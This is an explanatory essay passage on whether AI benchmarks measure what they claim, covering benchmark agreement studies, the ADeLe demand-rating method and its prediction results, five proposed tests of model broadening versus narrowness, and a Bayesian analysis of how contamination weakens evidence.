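Even a benchmark that never leaked may not measure the ability it is named for. Social scientists call this a problem of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that the problem was widespread.

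One way to check validity is to see which measurements agree. Two thermometers should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a barometer. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property each was supposed to measure, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models.

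Benchmarks for different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked models as similarly as benchmarks for the same ability did. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, mattered more than a shared subject. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

Like the general factor, this fits a deep world, but it could also arise because tests labelled "reasoning" and "knowledge" contain similar exam questions.

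### Rating tasks by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates questions on 18 scales according to what they require, rather than relying on the names of their benchmarks. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person.

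Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+". GPT-4o used written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

For example, suppose Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

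A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question demands 4, and its strength on the third scale doesn't help.

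The ADeLe Team used these ratings to compare what 14 benchmarks claim to measure with what their questions demand. The best match was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero. The standard is strict, because almost any written maths problem also tests reading, but the results show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict from the ratings which questions each of 15 models would answer correctly. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For comparison, they trained a language model to make the same predictions from the text of the questions.

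| What the program had to predict | Using ADeLe ratings | Using the question's text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That figure seems to be the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and only 0.71 for o1, the strongest model tested.

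The predictions for unfamiliar benchmarks are some evidence that different tasks draw on shared abilities. But those benchmarks were unfamiliar only to the prediction program, and the models may have trained on similar questions. The program may also succeed partly by identifying questions that are hard for every model. ADeLe is more useful here for forecasting what a model should score on a new test before anyone runs it.

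### Five tests

| Test | Broadening predicts | Lasting narrowness predicts | Main confound | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models, one trained without a particular field | After a short introduction to the field, it nearly catches up | It stays far behind | Traces of the field remain in its data | Developers, or groups with open training data |
| Sealed test in an unusual field | Scores match a forecast based on general ability | Scores fall well short, even in newer models | The forecast misjudges the field's difficulty | Independent evaluators |
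| Record of known weaknesses | Weaknesses disappear even if nobody targets them | Only targeted weaknesses disappear | Undisclosed training | Evaluators, with access to developers' records |
| Learning curve in a new job | Work improves for weeks, including on new kinds of case | Improvement soon stops or covers only repeated cases | Colleagues adapt to the model | Employers working with a developer |
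| Reworded or restructured versions of mastered tasks | Scores hardly change | Scores drop sharply | The new versions are harder | Anyone who can use the model |

**Leaving out a field.** A developer would train two models the same way, but replace everything about one field, such as a programming language, in the second model's data with the same amount of other text. Both models would then get the same short manual for the language, since the second model couldn't otherwise know its commands. The test would measure how close the second model comes to the first at using the language, and whether the gap is smaller for larger pairs of models.

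Most existing transfer experiments leave a field out only after pretraining has covered it. Spiesberger and colleagues say nobody has yet tried a true hold-out, in which outsiders can verify that the training and test material are strictly separate. Such a test would be expensive, and the filters that miss most semantic duplicates would also leave much of the field in the training data. A group with open data could start with a small model and an obscure language.

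Epoch AI's idea of an unusual benchmark would be more informative if testers published a forecast first. They might write 200 problems about finding faults in mechanical looms, rate the demands of each, and give them to people to check the difficulty. Before running the test, they would publish the score they expect from each model. Kearns found that separating a model's size from its abilities predicted performance on held-out tasks better than an existing method based on scaling laws, so the forecast should probably separate them too.

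Contamination can also mislead this test in the opposite direction. If it raised scores on the familiar benchmarks by ten points, the forecast based on them would be too high, and even a broad model would fall short of it on the loom questions. Testers should therefore look at several generations of models, because a persistent shortfall is better evidence of narrowness than a single low score. Each round needs new questions, because running the test usually sends them to the developer's servers, and they could end up in the training data for later models.

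Evaluators could collect 200 tasks that current models repeatedly fail, publish a random half, and keep the other half secret. If models are broadening, they should improve on the secret tasks almost as quickly as on the published ones. If developers have to fix each weakness separately, models should improve much faster on the published tasks.

The random split matters because newer models are usually better at everything, so a later model would improve on both halves anyway. It also controls for tasks that models failed by bad luck, which should be about equally common in each half. But a developer might discover a secret weakness through customer complaints and train on it. Evaluators would need the developer's records to rule that out.

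**Learning a job.** An employer could give a model and several newly hired people the same work, documents and access to colleagues, then grade their work every week for three months. The work should include new kinds of cases, since a model that improves only on repeated cases may just be looking up old answers. A second copy of the model would do the same work but lose its notes every evening. The difference between the two copies' grades would show how much the model had learned from experience.

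Colleagues may learn which tasks to keep away from the model, which would distort the result. Assigning cases at random would prevent this. An employer could reasonably count any memory that comes with the product as part of the system, as with the harnesses in ARC-AGI-3.

**Changing familiar tasks.** This test needs the fewest resources, and researchers already run versions of it. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and on versions that described the key people or things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 54.5% on the reworded ones.

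This is weak evidence of narrowness. The models are old, there were only about 17 questions per subject, and another table in the paper gives the average drop as 11.5 points. GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only one of the six models that didn't do worse on the indirect ones. An indirect description also adds a step, because the reader has to work out what it refers to. A fair test would check that people given both versions find them equally hard.

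Rewording a question can reveal that a model memorised its exact words, but a model trained on differently worded versions of the question would still pass. Changing the structure of the problem is a stricter test. For example, if a model can calculate the monthly payment on an ordinary loan, a tester could ask it to do the same for a loan on which the borrower skips every third payment. The usual formula gives the wrong answer, but someone who understands interest can still work out the right one.

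### How much one result should change our minds

Suppose someone thinks broadening and lasting narrowness are equally likely. Before a sealed test, she decides that a model has a 0.7 probability of matching its forecast if models are broadening and 0.2 if they are not. The model matches it. Her new probability for broadening is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.78.

The result is 3.5 times as likely under broadening, so even odds become 3.5 to 1.

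She then learns that the questions may have leaked. Suppose that under either view, the chance of a leak is 50% and a model trained on the leaked questions would match the forecast with probability 0.9. The probability of the result is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.80 under broadening and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 under narrowness, so the odds are now only about 1.5 to 1.

| Chance of a leak | Probability of the result under broadening | Probability under narrowness | New probability of broadening |
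|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 59% |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 50% |

Doubt about contamination weakens a success as evidence much more than it weakens a failure. If the model had missed its forecast on a test that certainly hadn't leaked, her probability for broadening would have fallen to 27%. With a 50% chance of a leak, it would still have fallen to 31%, because leaked questions should have made the test easier. Doubt about whether the model performed as well as it could weakens a failure more. If there were a 50% chance of a technical problem that makes models fail 90% of the time under either view, a failure would lower her probability only to 41%.

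Several tests can make up for the weakness of one. Two independent successes would raise her probability to 92% if neither test could have leaked. If each test had a 50% chance of having leaked, they would raise it to 68%, or less if the same leak could have exposed both.
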